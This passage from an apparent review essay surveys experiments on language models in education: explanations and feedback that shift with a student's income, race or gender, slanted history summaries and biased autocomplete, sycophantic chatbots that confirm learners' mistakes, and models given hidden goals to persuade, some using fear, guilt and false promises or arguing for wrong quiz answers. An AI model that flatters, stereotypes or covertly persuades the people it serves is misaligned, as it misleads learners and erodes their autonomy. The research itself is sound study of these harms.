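$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

If the words average 1.5 syllables, cutting sentences from 20 words to 10 lowers the Flesch-Kincaid reading grade from 9.9 to 6.0, even if the ideas stay the same. A low reading grade may therefore mean a less ambitious explanation or just a clearer one.

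Income and disability affected the models' choices most, and sex and race least. The direction of the effect depended on the task. GPT-4o chose harder ready-made explanations for disabled students than for others, but wrote easier ones for them. Attempts to avoid bias could also be uneven. Llama 3.1-405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students, but less than 20% of the time for everyone else.

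The content changed as well. When GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student, it described two friends trading apples and oranges. For a high-income student, it referred to international business and investments. The fruit example might suit any beginner, but a student who never gets beyond it will struggle to follow an argument about trade policy.

The summary scores in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* don't measure how large these effects are, because the formula divides each difference by the spread within its group of characteristics. If a group contained only two characteristics, their scores would always be +1 and −1, whether the explanations differed by a tenth of a grade or by ten grades.

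In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles, on problems that included some from India's engineering entrance exam. On the exam problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged a grade level of 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. The averages for American students were 11.2 and 10.6.

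These correspond to Cohen's d values of 0.21 and 0.30. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Income effects across all the models and tasks ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. Caste and race had no significant effect in most comparisons, but disadvantages could add up, and the gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grades.

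One example shows both the problem and the weakness of the measure. Qwen 2.5-32B explained how to find the phase angle in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor. Its explanation scored at grade 18.7 for a high-income man from a big city who attended one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), and at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income man from a rural tribal community who attended a state college. The simpler explanation began with what a capacitor does and reached the length limit before it got to the answer.

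The grades don't measure whether the physics is right, and both explanations contain the same mistake. They subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor, but voltages in such a circuit can't be subtracted that way, and the correct figure is about 173. The first explanation still gives the correct angle because its last step doesn't use the wrong number. Either version would have misled a student who wanted to understand the method.

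Gupta and colleagues found that background affected the explanations students got even when they had passed the highly competitive exam for admission to the IITs. Low- and middle-income IIT students from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than their privileged classmates did.

### Different feedback on the same essay

A model that has a student's essay to read has much less need to guess what the student can do. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that looks like a face. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, wrote comments on each essay several times. The prompt included either no information about the writer or one sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

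For each description, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most distinguished the resulting feedback from feedback for a comparison group, usually White, male or high-achieving students. They then calculated what percentage of the words in the feedback came from this list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic:

| Description added to the prompt | Share of listed words without a description | Increase in percentage points |
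|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 2.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |

In feedback for Black students, listed words such as "powerful", "perspective" and "systemic" rose from about one word in 100 to about three. Hispanic students got more comments about English and family, girls got more about feelings and respect, and White students got more about evidence and claims. This matters for autonomy because a pupil who is praised for a powerful story, but not asked whether the evidence supports it, misses practice in assessing reasons.

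The percentages overstate the effect somewhat. Tan and colleagues chose words that were common in certain feedback and then counted them in that same feedback, which almost guaranteed some increase. Choosing the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half would have been a fairer test. The word lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the essay topic. They overlapped by only 24% to 38% between the two topics, compared with 63% to 72% for the other descriptions.

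A model that corrects more grammar in the same essay because the student is labelled "Hispanic" is applying a stereotype instead of responding to the student's work. Grammar advice could be reasonable tailoring for someone who is learning English, but the essay already shows how well the student writes English, and the label adds nothing to that.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, concentrated on gender. They gave six models 600 essays and converted the feedback into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then measured the distance between the embeddings of feedback on paired versions of an essay. In one test, they changed gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" to "she". Replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback from all six models, with a Cohen's d of 0.26 to 0.29. Replacing female words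 with male ones had no detectable effect. The two substitutions were made in different essays, though, which may explain part of the contrast.

In the other test, the prompt described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. The difference between the feedback given to John and to Emily was small for GPT-5 mini (0.20), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and very large for Llama 3-8B (1.19). The two DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no difference. The school changed along with the name and pronouns, so gender may not be the only cause.

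The distance between embeddings can show that feedback differs, but not that it is worse. Du and colleagues therefore compared the wording, and report that boys got more suggestions that left the decision to them, such as "you could", while girls got more instructions. The difference was tiny, with GPT-4o mini using 28 expressions like "you could" per 100 words for boys and 27.1 for girls. It used 25.5 when the prompt gave no gender, so girls still got slightly more freedom than students whose gender was not given.

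Marks affect students more directly than comments do, and a model may treat students differently even when it isn't told their backgrounds. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models picked up clues about students' backgrounds from the way they wrote. Its own test therefore omits any description of the student and varies only the writing style. This is closer to real marking, where a teacher might paste in an essay without describing its author.

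### The same mathematics in three languages

A tutor's answer can change with the language it is written in or with information about the student's language background. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of background by writing every prompt in English and stating in some that the student had gone to a Hindi or regional-language school. Three of the four models wrote simpler explanations for these students, with effects of 0.14 to 0.26. Someone who learned physics in Hindi might welcome simpler English, but the models had no evidence of how well the student read English.

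Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *Investigating Bias*, changed the language of the whole exchange. They wrote 628 short exercises with ChatGPT, based on the German school curriculum for grades 2 to 10, and translated them from English into German and Arabic. Three models explained how to solve each exercise in each language. Other models then compared the three explanations for accuracy, clarity and teaching value, and the winner was the one that most of the judges ranked first:

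| Model | English best | German best | Arabic best | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-plus | 40% | 31% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 29% | 33% | 1% |

If language made no difference, each language would win about a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini's results were far from this, but Gemini's were fairly close, and its German explanations did worse than its Arabic ones. A school's choice of model could therefore matter more to an Arabic-speaking pupil than English's overall lead suggests.

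The judges may account for part of the gaps. Models that explain mathematics better in English may also recognise a good explanation more easily in English, and Arabic often needs fewer words, which could make a complete solution look brief. Teachers fluent in the languages could check this. The judges also often preferred one correct solution to another because it explained why the method works, so the gaps don't mean that the Arabic answers were wrong.

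Models probably perform worse in less common languages. Mahran and Simbeck cite a test of six models on four educational tasks in six languages other than English, in which the models did much worse in languages with little training data. A pupil who can follow English might get a better explanation by switching to it, but would then have to learn the mathematics in a second language.

### What simulated students leave out

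Tan and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects when they used names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels such as "a low-class financial background". Few students would describe themselves to a chatbot with such a label, and they are more likely to give a name. They may also mention their grades or interests, which leaves less for the model to infer. But a chatbot with months of stored conversations may have details, such as a part-time job or an unpaid bill, that the student never meant it to use in a university search.

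Simulated students also don't reply to the model's answers. A real applicant who notices that a list has no Indian universities can ask for some, and a student who finds an explanation too easy can say so. Real students may also get advice from other people, such as an older sister at university or a teacher who knows about scholarships.

The harm also depends heavily on how often real students follow the advice, which no audit can measure. Suppose a chatbot recommends a selective university to 60% of its richer users and 40% of its poorer ones, and one in ten of those who get the recommendation applies because of it. The 20-point gap in advice would create a two-point gap in applications. If half of them applied because of it, the gap would be ten points.

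Poorer students may also follow the advice more often, if they have fewer people to ask. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning real applicants lists written for richer or poorer profiles and recording where they apply.

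## Experiments on slanted information and writing help

Only experiments on people can show whether a slanted answer influences anyone, because simulated students can't change their minds. These experiments assign texts or tools at random, so a difference in opinions too large to be luck must come from the text or tool. Several teams have tested ordinary help that isn't meant to persuade, such as a summary of an event or a suggested end to a sentence.

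### Four summaries of the same events

Shu and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front campaign of 1968, in which student groups sought courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

One group read Wikipedia's accounts and three groups read summaries by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data, which produced accurate summaries with a liberal or a conservative framing. Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. Their scores ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

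| Summary | Average opinion | Cohen's d compared with Wikipedia | Chance that a random reader is more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | 50% |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 | 46% |

The last column follows from $d$ if opinions in both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread:

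$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the default summaries, $0.14/\sqrt{2}$ is about 0.10, and $\Phi(0.10)$ is about 0.54. If you picked one reader of each text at random, the reader of the default summary would be the more liberal one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a move from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. This is technically right, because 3.5 is the midpoint between the two labels, but it makes a tenth of a point sound like a lot. The average would rise by the same amount if one reader in ten moved up one point and the rest did not move.

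The default effect also looks fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Smaller groups give less precise results, so a real effect of 0.1 could easily go undetected in all three. But a further analysis comparing how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect" moderately favoured "no effect" in each group. A few extra liberals among the readers of the default summaries, by chance, could have produced part of the overall difference.

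The evidence that liberal framing has an effect is much stronger. Liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while conservative framing had a detectable effect only on conservatives. Readers of the two framings ended up 0.31 points apart, although both framings were accurate and came from the same model. Whoever writes the instructions for a school's AI history tutor could therefore influence pupils more than the model's own lean does.

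The experiment had no control group that read nothing, so Wikipedia's own framing is part of every comparison. The default summaries may have moved readers to the left, or Wikipedia may have moved them to the right. Which of these happened hardly matters to a school choosing between the two sources.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Autocomplete can suggest opinions to students as they write essays. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects writers' views in two experiments with 2,582 people. They built a simple word processor in which a language model suggested phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept by pressing tab. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view",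 and the assistant suggested adding that it should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help, another got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect.

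For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used the assistant shifted their views towards the position it favoured, while people who wrote without it didn't change theirs.

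Half a point is several times the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of questions. The assistant was also deliberately biased, so the experiments show what a company or government could do with autocomplete, but not how much ordinary autocomplete influences people.

#### Why writing might change the writer

The usual explanation is that people come to believe what they have written. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, and Williams-Ceci described three of them to Dolan:

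- Cognitive dissonance: having written one thing while thinking another is uncomfortable, so people adjust the opinion they report.
- Self-perception: people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have written, much as another reader would.
- Biased scanning: writing for one side keeps that side's arguments in mind and leaves less room for the others.

The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these three explanations. The comparison with the list fits all three, since people who only read the arguments didn't have them inserted into their own essays. A more mundane explanation is that people may read a list quickly and only once, whereas suggestions keep appearing just when a writer is looking for words.

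About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. This is hard to explain if writing caused the shift, unless the suggestions influenced the sentences people composed themselves. People who reject every suggestion may also differ in other ways, so the comparison between them and the control group is no longer randomized.

#### Warnings that didn't work

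Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied it had influenced them. The first answer is hard to interpret, because anyone persuaded by the suggestions would naturally find them reasonable.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they started writing and others immediately after they finished. Neither warning reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the advance warning to help because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

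This is some of the most direct evidence that learners may be unable to correct for a slant. A writer can know that a tool favours standardised testing without knowing how far their own opinion has moved in the past ten minutes, or what it would have been without the tool. Many proposals for protecting students nevertheless assume that a student who knows about a bias can allow for it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, which seems sensible, though the experiments didn't test it.

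### Agreement that looks like evidence

Sycophancy can mislead even a student who reasons perfectly, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

They use a game that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to find the rule behind them. A student guesses "even numbers that go up by two", although the real rule is "any three even numbers". The chatbot then offers another example, 8-10-12. A perfect reasoner would update with Bayes' rule:

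$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

The probability of a rule $h$ after seeing an example $d$ is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of $d$ if $h$ is true. Suppose the student's narrow rule allows 10 examples and the broad rule allows 1,000, with all allowed examples equally likely under each rule. If the student starts by giving each rule a 50% chance, then seeing 8-10-12, which is a hundred times as likely under the narrow rule, makes the student 99% sure of that rule.

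That would be good reasoning if the chatbot drew its examples from the real rule, but then only one example in a hundred would fit the student's guess, and the first one would almost certainly refute it. A sycophantic chatbot picks an example because it fits the guess. The student would have seen something like 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so the example is not evidence for the guess.

If half the students in a class guess the narrow rule and half the broad one, and the chatbot agrees with everybody, the first half become 99% sure of the wrong rule and the second half become almost certain of the right one. The class's average belief in the wrong rule is still exactly 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result that individuals grow more confident but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

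They then had 557 adults play three rounds of the game with versions of GPT-5.1. In each round, players stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100:

| Examples that the chatbot gave | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradicted the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that confirmed the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
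| Default, with no instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default model did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess. A fifth version had instructions to praise players enthusiastically but none about which examples to pick, and 11.8% of its players found the rule. So flattery may do less damage than the choice of examples, which is harder to notice.

Seven in ten players who saw random examples still failed, but those players mostly stopped believing their wrong guesses, which has some value for a learner. This group also had the most people who never gave a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), so its results may look a little better than they should. The game took about five minutes, and players had nothing at stake.

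### Students who didn't notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested sycophancy on people learning a subject. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs. Each student wrote down what they thought was wrong and then spent 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed the student's mistaken ideas for one program and corrected them for the other.

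Students closed 49.3% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one when they used the correcting chatbot, and 4.8% when they used the sycophantic one. The 4.8% isn't reliably different from no improvement. Only the correcting chatbot made students less confident in their wrong beliefs. Although students used both chatbots within an hour and a half, 71% noticed no difference between them.

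We can't infer much about ordinary chatbots from the size of the gap, because Bo and colleagues designed their two chatbots to differ as much as possible and gave both a list of each student's misconceptions, which another model had worked out using the solutions. Results also varied widely between students. But the students' failure to notice is easier to generalise, because a student at home sees only one chatbot's answer and has even less to compare it with.

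Sycophancy can also affect how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study in the journal Science, tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

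The Stanford team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who got a critical version, and half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict. Telling people that the advice came from a person rather than an AI made no detectable difference.

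Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison. The critical chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so part of the gap may exist because disapproval made people doubt themselves. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers tended to take them as approval. A tutor may face the same difficulty if students hear "that's one way to look at it" as a yes.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people preferred sycophantic replies and trusted them more, but rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. This may be because the models seldom told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. A history tutor that did this would more often leave out historians who disagree with the student.

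These results may not apply to schools, because the participants' average age was 38. Sparks (2026) draws lessons for classrooms in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That’s Bad for Students* but acknowledges that the research was on adults.

### Does flattery persuade?

A voice experiment suggests that sycophancy and persuasion may work separately. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. A control group recorded their own views instead, so the researchers could separate the model's influence from the effect of just thinking about the question.

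People who talked to a version with no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", compared with the control group. When the model had instructions to hold that position, though not to persuade anyone, the shift was 0.96 points. Instructions to hold the opposite position produced a shift of 0.38 points the other way. A model's default lean can therefore influence people in conversation as well as in print, although some participants may have given the answer they thought more respectable.

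The model was sycophantic in 98% of the conversations in which it had no assigned position and about 87% of the others. Sycophancy was associated with users feeling more strongly that the model agreed with them, being in a better mood and believing that the conversation had been persuasive. It had no detectable association with how much their opinions changed.

Frantzi and colleagues treat this as a challenge to the idea that sycophancy makes models persuasive. The evidence is rather weak because almost every conversation was sycophantic, so only about 40 of the 452 were available for comparison, and these were not randomly assigned. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44. That range includes an effect as large as the model's whole default influence.

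A better reason to separate the two is that people who initially disagreed with the default model changed their opinions more than those who already agreed with it. A model that merely echoed its users couldn't have caused that. The default model seems to have praised people while giving them arguments for the other side. A student could leave such a conversation feeling understood, without realising that their opinion had changed.

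### News summaries with less slant

AI summaries can also reduce political bias. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the built-in tools of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet to summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. GPT-5.2 then rated the slant of each article and its three summaries.

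About 28% of summaries of left-leaning articles and 33% of summaries of right-leaning ones were less slanted than the originals. Summaries of neutral articles stayed neutral 95% of the time. The summaries also had a less angry tone and were mostly accurate. On average, the article supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining sentences contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

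This doesn't contradict the experiment on history summaries, because the comparison texts differed. Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, whose editors already aim for neutrality, while many of the news articles were openly partisan. The same mild lean could make an encyclopedia entry more slanted and a partisan editorial less so. The tasks differ too. A browser summarises a text it is given, but a model that writes about a strike without a source text also has to select the facts.

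The summaries removed some kinds of slant more often than others. They toned down 41% of articles that favoured the Republican Party but only 23% of those that were hostile to it. If a student read summaries of 100 articles of each kind, about 59 of the favourable ones and 77 of the hostile ones would keep their stance. A balanced reading list would therefore become unbalanced, even though most of the changes reduced bias. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may simply reflect how journalists express praise and hostility.

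Another possible weakness is that a language model rated the slant. If GPT-5.2 has the same lean as the models that wrote the summaries, it could rate summaries with that lean as neutral. Its ratings of ideological bias agreed with human ratings 80% of the time, but the check covered only 25 articles and their summaries.

Reducing slant can also make a text less useful to a learner. A teacher might assign two opposing editorials so that pupils can practise spotting loaded words and missing evidence. A pupil who reads only the browser's calmer summaries loses the clues to each writer's position. The study measured only the texts, so it is unknown whether people who read such summaries end up with more balanced opinions.

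### Whether small shifts add up

A one-time effect of a tenth of a point would hardly matter to anyone's education. But a student may read thousands of AI answers before graduating, and none of these experiments followed people for nearly that long.

How much the total grows depends mostly on how quickly each shift fades. Suppose that every slanted text moves a student's opinion by $s$, and that a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After $n$ texts, the total is

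$$s\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $s = 0.1$ and half of the shift remains each time, the total never passes 0.2 points, however much the student reads. If 90% remains, the total approaches 1 point, which is the distance from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal" on the scale that Shu and colleagues used. If nothing ever faded, 40 texts would move a student from one end of the scale to the other, which is clearly unrealistic. The experiments on summaries and autocomplete measured opinions soon after people had read or written something, so we can't use them to estimate $r$.

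Some evidence suggests that AI bias can influence people beyond a single answer. In Glickman and Sharot (2025), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy and saw a biased algorithm's answer each time. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answers about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had followed biased advice in a simulated medical task later made the same kind of mistake without the advice. However, both studies used judgements about images, and people may hold on to political opinions differently.

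Longer experiments with chatbots are possible. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial on loneliness and emotional dependence. The kind of chatbot people used made no significant difference, though those who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier. Four weeks is short compared with a degree, and a similar trial on slanted information would have to measure beliefs.

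In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, GPT-3.5's descriptions of people strengthened or reversed gender stereotyping, depending on how the researchers had slanted them. Years of exposure to a model could therefore weaken a prejudice that a student picked up elsewhere. Teachers, friends and books will also influence the student in other directions, unless they have started to draw on the same model.

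Small shifts can add up across people much sooner than within one person. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to decide an American election. Pupils in a class could likewise come to disagree less, even if no one pupil had changed much.

### When accurate text changes an opinion

On most accounts of manipulation, the default history summaries aren't manipulative, because nobody asked for their slant. A conservative framing that a school requests and presents as neutral might be manipulative, even if it changed opinions no more than the default summaries did.

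Some of the change in opinion may also be reasonable, since learning how little shipyard workers earned gives a reader a reason to sympathise with the strike. Researchers could test whether the omissions matter by giving everyone both the liberal and the conservative summary, in random order. If opinions were the same whichever summary people read first, a second source would be enough to undo the slant. If the first summary still had more influence, students would have more reason to worry about which account a chatbot gives by default.

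The autocomplete experiments come closer to showing manipulation, because the model's arguments had more effect as suggestions than as a list. If people had changed their minds only because the arguments were good, the list should have worked about as well, so the way the arguments were presented must have added to their influence. This isn't necessarily sinister, since good teachers also choose when to make a point. But autocomplete puts the point into the pupil's essay in the pupil's own voice, which a teacher speaking in class doesn't do.

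The failed warnings complicate the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. People who were warned before writing knew the assistant was biased, yet their views shifted as much as everyone else's. They may not have been able to notice its effect on them, so part of the influence stayed hidden even after the researchers disclosed the bias.

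## Experiments with models told to persuade

A company that sells a study tool can tell the underlying model to persuade students of a particular view, and the students normally won't see the instruction. GPT-4o's history summaries shifted readers' views slightly without any such instruction. Several teams have measured how much a model can shift people's views when told to persuade them.

### A hidden goal, with and without tricks

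For the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, so nobody could already have an opinion about them. Every experiment followed the same steps:

1. People gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary sum between the two funds.
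2. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side.
3. Everyone gave their opinion again.
4. They decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

Half the people who talked to Gemini got a version told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The other version was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent facts.

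Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale on their own side, say from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone who had started on the opposite side from the model crossed the midpoint. These are the odds ratios compared with the cards:

| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
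|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Goal and cues | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | Goal and cues | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Goal and cues | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Goal and cues | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

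In finance, 327 of the 502 people who could flip did so after talking to the version with cues, compared with 153 of the 435 who read cards. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.44$$

As percentages, these are 65% and 35%, so the model nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides. This is a large effect, but much smaller than "3.44 times as likely" suggests.

People's actions changed less than their beliefs. In finance, 62% of people staked some of their bonus after talking to the version with cues, compared with 52% after reading cards. The effects on donations in public policy and on both kinds of action in health were too small to distinguish from chance.

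The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference from the cards is due to the hidden goal. A conversation lets people ask about whatever confuses them, and a neutral chatbot might also have changed some people's minds.

### More tricks, little more success

Another language model searched Gemini's public policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a goal, so a model may use such cues even when nobody asks for them. Both rates are rough, because the model that counted the cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

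When told to use cues, Gemini used them in more than three times as many replies, but this made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes in public policy. Across all three subjects, the instruction made a detectable difference in only three of twelve comparisons, and none of the three was in what people did.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, so these cues may have backfired. People were more likely to change their minds where the model blamed other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

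A school that checks a study tool by searching its replies for threats and false promises would detect process harm, but would learn little about whether the tool was changing pupils' minds.

The pupils might not notice either. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The version with only a goal averaged 3.70 in public policy and 3.56 in finance, so people leaned towards calling a one-sided adviser balanced.

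In health, the average was only 2.48. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable, and its influence was weakest. The version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick rigidly to the information in its instructions.

The cards were also more effective in health, where 46% of the people who could flip did so after reading them, compared with 35% in finance and 31% in public policy. The health cards contained reviews supposedly written by people who had tried the supplements, which may be more persuasive than financial analysts' opinions. A model can therefore look weak because the material it is compared with is persuasive. Likewise, a history tutor that seems influential compared with a dull textbook might seem harmless compared with a good one.

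### India, Britain and the United States

Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up money.

These comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign or donate regardless of what they had read, so the figures don't show that AI has more influence over people in India. The policies and investment funds also differed between countries.

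The differences still matter because most research on AI persuasion has sampled WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. All seven recruited through online panels, mostly in the United States. If a company tested a study tool only on British pupils and measured only their opinions, it could badly misjudge what pupils in India would do after using it.

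### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Taking a quiz resembles studying more than choosing an investment fund does. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human partners earned a bonus for persuading the quiz taker. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might not be helpful.

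| Quiz takers' partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points or lowered it by 15.1, while human partners changed it by 7.8 points in either direction. People whom Claude misled did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Misleading people may have seemed to have the larger effect because accuracy that starts at 70% has more room to fall than to rise.

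Suppose that a tutor argues for the right answer on a share $p$ of questions and the wrong answer on the rest. If its influence stayed the same, students' expected accuracy would be

$$82.4p + 55.1(1-p)$$

This equals 70.2, the score without help, when $p$ is about 0.55. A tutor that gave misleading answers to 5% of questions and honest answers to the rest would raise the average score to 81%. A school that judged the tutor by test results would consider it a success, even if all the misleading answers concerned the same political topic.

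The experiment measured which answers people chose but not whether they could explain them, so a higher score doesn't show that students understand more, either. Someone who picks the right answer because a confident partner recommended it might have picked the wrong one for the same reason.

People did become more suspicious of Claude. Its influence fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but didn't fall detectably when it argued for right ones. After people had resisted a wrong argument and stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer, they followed about 60% of Claude's later recommendations, down from about 73%. Human partners didn't lose influence in this way.

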